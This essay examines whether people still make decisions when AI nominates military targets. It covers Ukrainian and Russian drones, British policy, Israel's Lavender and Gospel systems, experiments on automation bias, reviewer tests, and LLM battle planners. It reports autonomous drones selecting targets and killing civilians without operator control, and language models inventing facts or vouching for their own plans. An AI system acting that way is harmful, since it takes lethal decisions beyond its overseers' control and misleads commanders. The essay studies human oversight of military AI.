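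### Ukraine and the jammed radio link

Ukraine offers the best evidence that war pushes armed forces to delegate. AI-guided drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, uses computer vision to recognise and attack types of military target that people specified in advance.

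Ukraine's drones are left to choose targets because their radio links break, and the time that review takes has little to do with it. Once the link fails, the drone can't consult an operator, and the alternative to letting it choose is usually to lose it. A headquarters with working communications and a lawyer nearby can still consult people, so the drones don't justify shortening its review, though it may have other good reasons to do so. Their example does support deciding beforehand what a weapon may attack if it loses contact.

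Russia reportedly flies Lancet drones that can find targets by themselves, but it is unclear how much people take part in the final decision. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in Ukraine. Russia suffered none of the harm from delegating that decision.

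### Britain's targeting plans

Britain shows how a state's fear of its rivals can shape its policy and spending. In May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries won't observe the same limits. The Greek news site in.gr reports in *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) that he was referring to exceptional cases and saw no conflict with official policy. The policy, set in 2022, requires human involvement appropriate to the context whenever a weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target. That wording is broad enough to allow Carns's reading, so a minister who thinks fast combat calls for very little human involvement could remove most human review without changing the policy.

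Britain is investing in faster targeting. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that will develop "advanced digital decision-supporting capabilities" for Asgard, its AI targeting programme, under a four-year contract, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Britain is also spending more than £1 billion on a Digital Targeting Web that connects sensors to weapons so that commanders can decide and strike faster. In August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data.

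*UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, argues that faster targeting reduces people to rubber-stamping the machine's output. The group hasn't measured this effect, and a faster system with enough reviewers might avoid it. Ministers haven't published how much time a British reviewer will have. The defence minister Luke Pollard has told Parliament that human responsibility and accountability must remain in decisions on the use of force, but a reviewer with one minute per target would still be formally responsible.

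### Does speed win?

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has long questioned whether speed makes a state safer. NTI's *Risky Business* summarises his view: a country that fights at machine speed may lose sooner as well as win sooner. Leaders who expect to lose that quickly might decide to launch nuclear weapons as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, or authorise lower commanders in advance to fire them. An army's advantage in battle could therefore put its own country in more danger by frightening the enemy into such decisions. Horowitz adds that haste makes people rely on quick intuition instead of careful reasoning.

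Horowitz doesn't conclude that armed forces will hand over control. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes, and leaders don't like to give up their power to stop a conflict from escalating. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining what to hit, according to AP, but only if people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Horowitz also expects that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the fewer risks it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. In the game, a state with that confidence loses less by being slow.

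These are good reasons to expect restraint with nuclear weapons, where a mistake could destroy the state that makes it, but they are weaker for ordinary targets. A wrong strike on a warehouse mostly hurts the people inside, and the attacker may not notice the error for weeks. Armed forces also tolerate many accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Armed forces that accept such losses among their own people may well accept some errors in targeting.

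Horowitz argues that fast detection can give the person who decides more time, which may be his most useful point for a headquarters. If software spots a missile launch earlier, the commander has longer to think. The same is true for the warehouse if the command uses the saved minutes for review.

### Does cheap prediction make judgement more valuable?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, object to the argument on economic grounds. They treat AI as a cheap way to make statistical predictions, such as that a grey shape in a video is probably a launcher. They distinguish prediction from judgement, which is deciding what matters, for example how sure one must be before risking the lives of people nearby. When the price of one thing falls, demand rises for the things used with it. Cheap prediction should therefore make good data and clear judgement more valuable, and war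 is often short of both. They expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction and controversy to war, and to make people's role in it more important.

The essay in War on the Rocks describes a case that software would struggle to settle. Intelligence officers find an enemy commander in a compound. A strike would be lawful, but the compound is near an important cultural site and the commander is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Then he prepares to leave. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force *could* lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it *should*. Better prediction helps answer the legal question by improving the estimate of civilian harm, but it helps much less with the policy question, which depends on how much the talks are worth.

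People can exercise their judgement in advance, but only for cases they foresee. A commander might allow strikes on launchers when confidence is above a set level and estimated civilian harm is below a set limit, and let the software apply that rule a thousand times. But nobody would have written a rule for a ceasefire that only a few diplomats knew of.

A more troubling reply is that human judgment can become more valuable even as armed forces use less of it. The minutes a reviewer takes are counted in that month's cycle time. Refusing a strike may have allowed talks to continue or kept a town passing information to the army, but nobody will credit the reviewer with either in a report. Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right about how much human judgment armies need, it may be wrong to read them as predicting how much armies will use.

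A War on the Rocks essayist argues that democracies have a more self-interested reason for restraint, because it holds alliances together and keeps voters behind a war. If so, errors would be more damaging even to a government that cares little about foreign civilians, provided that allies and voters learn of them and respond. The essayist also concedes that no military can keep its present form of review and use AI at full speed, and wants a redesigned review in which AI helps to challenge target nominations.

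### When the prediction makes itself true

Stock traders have also competed on speed. Trading programs that act within milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes, and regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too far too fast. Because every trader has to stop at once, nobody loses by stopping. Scharre compares this with military competition but notes that no regulator stands above states, so they would have to agree on any such pause themselves.

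Until they do, what officials say in public affects what their rivals expect. A British defence official told the *Financial Times*, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". A planner in Moscow or Beijing can take that remark and Bloomberg's account of the American manual as evidence that Western armies will soon stop reviewing strikes. In the game where each state copies what it expects of the other, that planner now has a reason to delegate first, and the official's prediction would then come true partly because he made it. For this reason, Scharre advises governments to avoid talk of an AI arms race and to spend visibly on testing, which is more believable than a speech because it costs money.

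## How to tell whether a person still decides

A planner in Moscow can't see whether British officers read the files they approve. British ministers may not know either, because an officer's signature looks the same whether the approval took an hour or ten seconds. To find out, a command has to examine the conditions its reviewers work in and what they do when the software is wrong.

Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, asks governments to give commanders and operators enough training, time, authority and institutional support to question a machine's recommendations. She doesn't say how anyone would measure these. With two additions, her list becomes a test of five questions:

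- Does the reviewer have enough time?
- Does the reviewer have information that does not come from the system?
- Is the reviewer competent to judge the system's output?
- Can the reviewer refuse without penalty?
- Could the reviewer do the work without the system?

Each "no" removes one way a person could have changed the result, but a single "no" doesn't prove de facto delegation. A skilled reviewer with one minute may still notice a playground in the picture, for example.

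### Measuring the five conditions

Review time is the easiest to measure, because the software can log when a reviewer opens and closes each file. The median is more informative than the average. If reviewers spend an hour on each of ten files and ten seconds on each of the other ninety, the average is just over six minutes, but the median is ten seconds, which is all the time that most files received. A command can also time an experienced officer carrying out every required check, then count how many approvals took less time. Since a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it, the log should also record whether he opened the images behind the summary.

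Evaluators can measure the use of independent information by recording the share of approvals in which the reviewer used at least one item that the software neither produced nor selected. In the warehouse case, a new drone pass would count, but the software's estimate of civilian harm would not. Three reports based on the same intercepted phone call count as one item.

A seeded-error test measures competence. Testers give reviewers proposals known to be wrong, count how many they catch, and remove the false files before anyone can act on them. The errors should resemble those the software makes, such as nominating a farm truck under a tarpaulin as a target. The test also needs correct nominations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Small tests give rough estimates. If reviewers catch six of 20 errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 54 percent.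 If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to about 21 to 40 percent.

What happens after a reviewer rejects a nomination shows whether the reviewer has authority. A command can count how often superiors reinstate rejected nominations without new evidence, and check whether officers who frequently reject nominations get worse appraisals or lose their posts. Penalties can also be small and unofficial. If approving a file takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation, each rejection takes time that a reviewer with forty files to clear doesn't have. If nobody has ever rejected a nomination, the command could ask reviewers anonymously what they think would happen if they did.

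To test the last condition, the staff work without the software for one day of an exercise while someone records how many files they finish and how many errors get through. If output falls from 100 files a day to five, the commander can still reject any one nomination, but in practice she can't stop using the system.

### What the override rate can and can't show

Most commands probably won't have all these figures, but many could calculate their override rate, the share of machine proposals that reviewers reject or change. The override rate is useful only alongside the software's error rate.

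Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations and 100 are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors, they stop 30 and approve the other 70. Assuming they reject no correct nominations, they approve 970 targets, of which about 7 percent are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the reviewers reject or change only ten nominations. They can't have caught more than ten errors, so at least 90 got through, no matter how many signatures the procedure requires or how carefully the reviewers say they worked. In general, the share of errors caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, which here is 1 percent divided by 10 percent, or one tenth.

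A low override rate alone does not show that reviewers have stopped deciding, because careful reviewers would also rarely override an accurate system. If only ten of 1,000 nominations are wrong, reviewers who reject ten may have caught every error or rejected only correct nominations. The override rate is 1 percent in both cases.

A high override rate is not reassuring either. If reviewers in the earlier example rejected 100 of the software's 1,000 nominations at random, their override rate of 10 percent would match the software's error rate, which might look ideal to an inspector. On average, though, they would catch only ten of the 100 errors and reject 90 correct nominations.

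To estimate the error rate, a command can take a random sample of nominations and have people who haven't seen the software's conclusions investigate them. It has to repeat this as the war changes. A falling override rate is especially hard to interpret without this check. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. So as software improves, reviewers may reject fewer nominations both because there are fewer errors and because they have stopped looking for them.

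### How Gospel and Lavender worked in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, is the most detailed public case for applying the test. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems there. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets, while Lavender concerns people. Aviv Kohavi, the army's chief of staff until early 2023, said that analysts used to produce 50 new Gaza targets a year and that the Gospel "machine" produced 100 a day.

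The best-known account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Officers set a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target.

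Before the war, an officer who wanted to bomb a militant's home had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior figure, find his address and establish when he was there. That was possible for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential target, whatever his rank, and there were too many to check this way. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence.

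The list of potential targets changed in size with the threshold and held 37,000 names at its peak. A 10 percent error rate would make about 3,700 of those names wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how many people were killed by mistake.

The error rate would have changed with the threshold too. A senior officer, "B.", told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold, under pressure from superiors to find more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10 percent of them are not militants. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 30 percent are not militants. Now 7,100 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 19 percent, are not militants. A commander who still relied on the 90 percent figure would expect about half as many errors as there were.

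B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, checking only that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of civilian harm followed this check.

B. said he did dozens of these 20-second checks a day. Even ninety would have taken him only half an hour. He no doubt had other work, but this suggests that the checks were short mainly because the army required so little of them, rather than because he had too many to do. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and men who had been given a militant's old phone. Listening for a male voice can't catch any of the men among them. If one wrong name in ten belonged to a woman, this check could catch at most 10 percent of the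 errors, however long the reviewer spent on it.

### The denial and the second investigation

The IDF rejects this account. In a public statement, it calls Lavender a database that organises existing intelligence and Gospel a tool that suggests where analysts should look (IDF, 2024). It says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says neither tool may be the sole basis for a target, however accurate the tool is.

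Most of the statement describes what the rules require. Officers can break a rule, or a wartime order can loosen it, so the statement could be accurate about the rules and the officers' testimony accurate about practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

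The IDF told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This part of its denial is harder to accept, because in 2023 the head of the data-science centre in its signals-intelligence unit gave a lecture about a machine that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, though he too insisted that people made the decisions.

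A later Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. It reports that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction.

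The five conditions look very different in the three accounts:

| Condition | +972 Magazine | IDF | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds for a suspected junior militant | No figure, but a thorough examination | Three minutes to five hours |
| Independent information | No need to look at the raw intelligence | The analyst checks the sources and adds others where relevant | One human-derived confirmation, sometimes none |
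| Competence | Telling a man's voice from a woman's was enough | Trained and authorised analysts | Some soldiers had little training with the tool |
| Authority to refuse | Officers had to treat the output much like an order | An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each have a say | The intelligence unit removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI |
| Working without the system | Possible for dozens of names, not for tens of thousands | The tools only add to existing methods | Software did a week's work in 30 minutes |

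None of the three gives the figures that would settle the matter, such as how many nominations reviewers rejected or how many known errors they caught. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence suggests the IDF uses AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders.

### Were the seconds the real problem?

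Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. Their footnote on the dispute cites The Washington Post's investigation.

Their second claim is better supported than their first. A vetting time of at least three minutes would conflict with B.'s 20 seconds if both described the same work, but B. was describing one check on junior targets in the first weeks of the war, while the range of three minutes to five hours covers both systems and many kinds of target. Dwoskin also quotes a person who said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. The 20-second figure comes from one officer alone and may not have been typical, but Dwoskin's investigation doesn't refute it.

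The claim about confidence levels fits both investigations. Sylvia (2025) explains that a low confidence threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, even with very good software. David Omand, a former head of the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

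If the IDF's description matches what happened, the analyst decided who was a militant and the commander decided whether to attack him. The software influenced them by directing their attention, and they may have given less of it to people it failed to flag.

If B.'s experience was typical, commanders chose to attack junior militants at home, and decided how sure the software had to be and how many civilians they were prepared to kill. The software's score then determined which men counted as junior militants. The decision about each man was in effect delegated to the software, though people had made the policy and were responsible for it.

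In Dwoskin's account, whether a person made the decision varied from one target to the next. An analyst who spent five hours on a file could well have made it, while a soldier who attacked without confirming the software's prediction left the decision to the software. Intelligence reports didn't distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told her. As a result, senior commanders often couldn't tell whether a person or the software had decided.

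Kahn and her co-authors attribute the human decision to whoever set the threshold. A general who accepts that one name in ten will be wrong has made a real and grave decision about a list, but he hasn't considered whether a particular man on it is a fighter or a civil-defence worker with a fighter's old phone. The IDF's procedures require an individual assessment for every strike and forbid approval by category, so even a carefully chosen threshold wouldn't satisfy them unless someone also examined each case.

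The same problem affects the estimate of civilian harm, which B. said came after his check. A soldier told Dwoskin that during a campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit estimated how many people remained in a district from the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a building showed green and its file could go to a commander. The method missed people whose phones were off and children without phones. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) likewise found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even with an hour to consider a green light, a commander would need another source, such as a phone call to the building, to discover that a family was still inside.

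### When reviewers have time and the label still sways them

Some critics doubt that better conditions would be enough. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that software changes how people classify what they see, often without their noticing. Her example is a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability because the training data contained few people who move like him. If the label matches what an officer already expects, the officer is unlikely to question it. Greipl thinks giving people time to engage critically may help but is "unlikely to be sufficient".

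Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that a system that only presents information leaves people free to judge it, but one that produces finished target profiles deprives the person approving them of the context needed to apply the laws of war. Approval, she says, then becomes a "nominal input". Her argument is too sweeping for analysts who can open the evidence behind a profile, as Dwoskin reports Israeli analysts could with a double click. It fits the senior commanders better, because they didn't know which findings came from an algorithm.

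A command can test Greipl's worry. It could take 100 old files on people whose true status it has since learned and give them to two similar groups of reviewers with the same amount of time, showing the software's label to only one group. If the group that sees the label classifies 65 people as fighters and the other group only 50, the label changed the verdict in at least 15 cases. That might be an improvement if those 15 were fighters whom the other group missed. If they were civilians, the label led reviewers to misclassify them despite the extra time.

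Such a comparison can't reveal a mistake that both groups share. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data. Reviewers who had learned the same loose definition would agree with the software about a rescue worker, whether or not they saw its label. To find that error, someone would have to check the definition against the laws of war.

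## What experiments show about people who take machine advice

Several research teams have used pictures and invented scenarios to test how people respond to machine advice about targets. They look for automation bias and for algorithm aversion, which can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

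### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten harder rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a plane whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

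People with the least background in AI changed their answers after advice from an AI about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a middling background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Even a middling background was very limited, since the average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to feel confident about AI but too little to recognise its limits.

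These percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they aren't rates of automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Among people who did badly in practice, those with little AI background improved their answer about half the time when they changed it on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70 percent of the time for those with the most background. The people with the most background seem to have been better at choosing when to take the advice.

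Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got full marks on both quiz questions about AI, so the top of the curve depends on few people. Horowitz and Kahn also compared different people instead of following the same people through a course. Their result is a reason to check whether a one-hour briefing on AI makes reviewers overconfident, but it doesn't show that such a briefing would.

### Cadets against the public

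In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the plane to check the answer themselves.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
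|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, counting only trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The 9.0 and 3.9 percent are shares of all these trials, but the AI gave wrong advice in only about half of them. Counting only those trials roughly doubles the rates, to 18.0 and 7.8 percent. Kahn and colleagues then adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, which gave 18.2 and 8.3 percent. These adjusted figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people accept a machine's mistakes.

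The results for right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues class the 45.1 and 44.4 percent as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But the 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The table has 516, so it must include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If about 258 of these trials had right advice, 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned it down 89 percent of the time. In most of those 229 trials, the cadet had probably already answered correctly and had nothing to change, since cadets got 77 percent right in the practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. So the nearly identical percentages don't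 show how averse either group was, or that the two were equally averse.

The same problem makes automation bias look smaller than it was. Some people who received wrong advice had already chosen the wrong answer, so the AI couldn't mislead them. If first answers were as accurate as during practice (52 percent for the public and 77 percent for cadets), wrong advice led people to abandon about 35 percent of correct answers among the public and 11 percent among cadets. This is a loose estimate because practice had no time limit, but it suggests that the gap between the groups is real and perhaps larger than published.

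The cause of this difference is less clear. The cadets knew more about AI, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Military training may have helped, or West Point may attract people who trust their own judgement. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became commonplace in between. Seeing chatbots make mistakes during those three years could have changed how people treat advice from an AI, even though, as Kahn and colleagues point out, recognising a plane requires no knowledge of technology. They argue that the timing therefore matters little.

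The cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested, and 4.6 percent of the time when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. The cadets sensibly gave weight to a claim about testing. An officer who does the same with a supplier's brochure will be misled if the claim is false.

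Several features of the test probably made automation bias less likely than it would be in a headquarters. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees a box around the vehicle from the start. The survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong about half the time, so nobody could come to depend on it. If consistently accurate advice makes people miss more errors, as Lyell and Coiera found, a reviewer who has seen six months of good nominations may be easier to mislead than these cadets were.

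The stakes were also low, since cadets earned only a tiny course bonus for finishing and no lives depended on their answers. Fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and none of the participants was yet a serving officer. The test also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

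*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. The researchers built a replica of a military decision-support system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limits.

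This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But the study compared trust in software with trust in people, and a reviewer may trust both too much. Approving fewer strikes on the software's advice would be a mistake only if the software were as reliable as the officers.

For the same reason, it isn't clear that adding detail to the screen improves decisions. The extra approvals are an improvement when the software is right but mistakes when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A command that adds explanations should therefore test them on wrong nominations as well as right ones.

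Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, asked 81 cadets and trainee officers in Australia to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and clicked to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some clips had labels like the ones computer-vision software produces, and some labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the participants' decisions. The group was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result is plausible because the gunners could see whether a man was holding a rifle or a camera. A commander who receives a confidence score and a summary has much less information for checking the machine's advice.

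*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many with decades of service. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of an imaginary AI technology used in a war against an equal opponent. The survey randomly varied features such as the technology's precision, its autonomy and the civilian deaths it caused. Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 for moderately precise technology and 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes, and their trust was higher when people kept some control and when international rules governed the technology.

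These preferences are sensible, but they don't show whether an officer would catch a wrong nomination. Stated trust may not even predict what officers approve. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that they can approve technologies they don't trust. Officers who say they distrust their software could therefore still approve most of what it proposes.

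### How a command could run its own test

A command can get more relevant answers with a seeded-error test on its own reviewers. It should run the test in an exercise, on a copy of the software with no connection to weapons. (Using seeded errors during daily operations needs further safeguards.)

Suppose a command wants to know whether a new training course helps. It chooses reviewers at random to take the course first, while the others wait. Both groups then review the same old files, for which investigators have since established the correct answers. The testers plant mislabelled farm trucks and other wrong nominations, along with a few files in which the software failed to warn about civilians, to test for errors of omission. The command counts both the wrong proposals each group approves and the right ones it rejects, because the course might only make people reject more of everything.

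The size of the test depends on the difference the command wants to detect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates of approving errors, the number of trials needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one, both common choices. With the West Point shares of 9 and 3.9 percent, *n* is about 360. Only half of those trials had wrong advice, so each group needs about 180 trials with wrong advice. The adjusted rates of 18.2 and 8.3 percent give 180 directly because they count only those trials.

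A sample of 180 errors per group is enough only if a different person reviews each one. In practice each reviewer handles several, and a careless reviewer tends to miss more than one. To allow for this, the command multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors each person sees and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If *m* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.1, the command needs 342 errors per group, and therefore about 35 reviewers. If each person sees 20 errors, it still needs about 27. Doubling everyone's work saves only eight people per group, so it is better to find more reviewers than to give the same ones more files.

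Few headquarters have 70 reviewers to spare. Several headquarters could pool their results, or one could test only for large differences. Distinguishing a 40 percent miss rate from a 20 percent one takes about 79 errors per group, or about 15 reviewers under the same assumptions. A small test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, so the command shouldn't report it as proof that the course is useless.

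If half the files are wrong, as in the aircraft experiments, reviewers will soon become suspicious. If only one in 20 is wrong, the test feels more like real work, but it takes 3,600 files to include 180 errors. A command might compromise at one in four, then repeat the test with new files after several months of ordinary use to see whether reviewers have become less careful.

No test of this kind covers a reviewer's whole job. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that good judgement includes noticing things that no rule anticipates. Testers can score a reviewer's answer on whether a truck was a launcher, but they often have no agreed answer on whether a commander should have waited. The test is necessary, but even if a reviewer catches every planted truck, senior officers still have to discuss cases with him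 to judge how well he would do the rest of the job.

### When orders demand reliance

Participants in all these experiments were free to disagree with the machine, but in a real command, orders may leave staff little room to do so. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote those procedures, not with the psychology of the person at the screen.

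This may explain how Israeli personnel could distrust software in an experiment while reviewers reportedly approved Lavender's names in seconds. Officers told +972 Magazine that they had to treat its output much like an order. If so, a reviewer could doubt the software and still approve the name. Similarly, Horowitz and Kahn attribute two accidents with Patriot missile batteries in 2003, which killed three people, partly to an established practice of defaulting to the system's automated settings and partly to failures in its tracking and identification.

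Individual bias can explain why one reviewer misses an error that a colleague with the same time and instructions catches, but not why a whole shift approves nearly everything because its orders leave no time to open the files. A command could separate the effect of orders from that of individual bias by planting errors in the files, giving half its reviewers their normal instructions, and telling the other half that the commander expects forty files an hour. If the first group approves 10 percent of the planted errors and the second approves 40 percent, the order causes most of the second group's mistakes, and a course on automation bias won't prevent those.

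## How to judge machine-made analysis and battle plans

Military staffs now get intelligence summaries and battle plans from large language models. Testers can plant a mislabelled farm truck among a reviewer's files because they know what the truck really was. Summaries and plans are harder to test because each contains dozens of claims and choices, only one of which may be wrong, and often nobody can say in advance what the right version would look like.

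Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarised public and commercially available material and answered questions about it. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought it best to treat such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", insightful but prone to making things up. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Language models also help staffs draft plans.

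These uses differ in how easily a person can check them. Checking a summary means comparing it with the documents behind it. Checking an answer also means looking for documents the model did not use, and checking a plan means predicting what the enemy will do.

### From a prompt to a plan

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early planner that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to produce courses of action. The researchers, who built it at the US Army's research laboratory, gave the model standing instructions to act as a commander's assistant and a few sentences of doctrine naming the main kinds of attack and defence. The user then typed in the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of every known unit with its location. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy the enemy and seize a position on the far side.

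Within seconds, the model returned a named plan, a short description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. The user could ask for changes in ordinary language. Once the user approved the plan, the software simulated it in a modified version of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, and reported the score and the losses on each side.

The best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert, which is impressive given that its units followed their opening orders to the end, while the expert directed his throughout. It also lost more of its own units than the expert did, probably because their orders never changed. But the test was easy in some ways. The enemy mostly stayed in fixed positions, and the researchers gave every plan the same two rounds of feedback, telling the model to send its aircraft against the enemy's aircraft and to split most of the remaining force towards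 the enemy's artillery. Those instructions make up a good part of a battle plan, so the people who wrote them deserve some credit for the improvement that followed.

The sample for each version of the system was also closer to five trials than to 50. Goecks and Waytowich simulated each of five plans ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, and they attribute the variation in results to differences between the plans.

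The model's instructions required it to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable. The same model wrote both the plan and the explanation, so the explanation isn't an independent check, though a commander might mistake it for a staff assessment.

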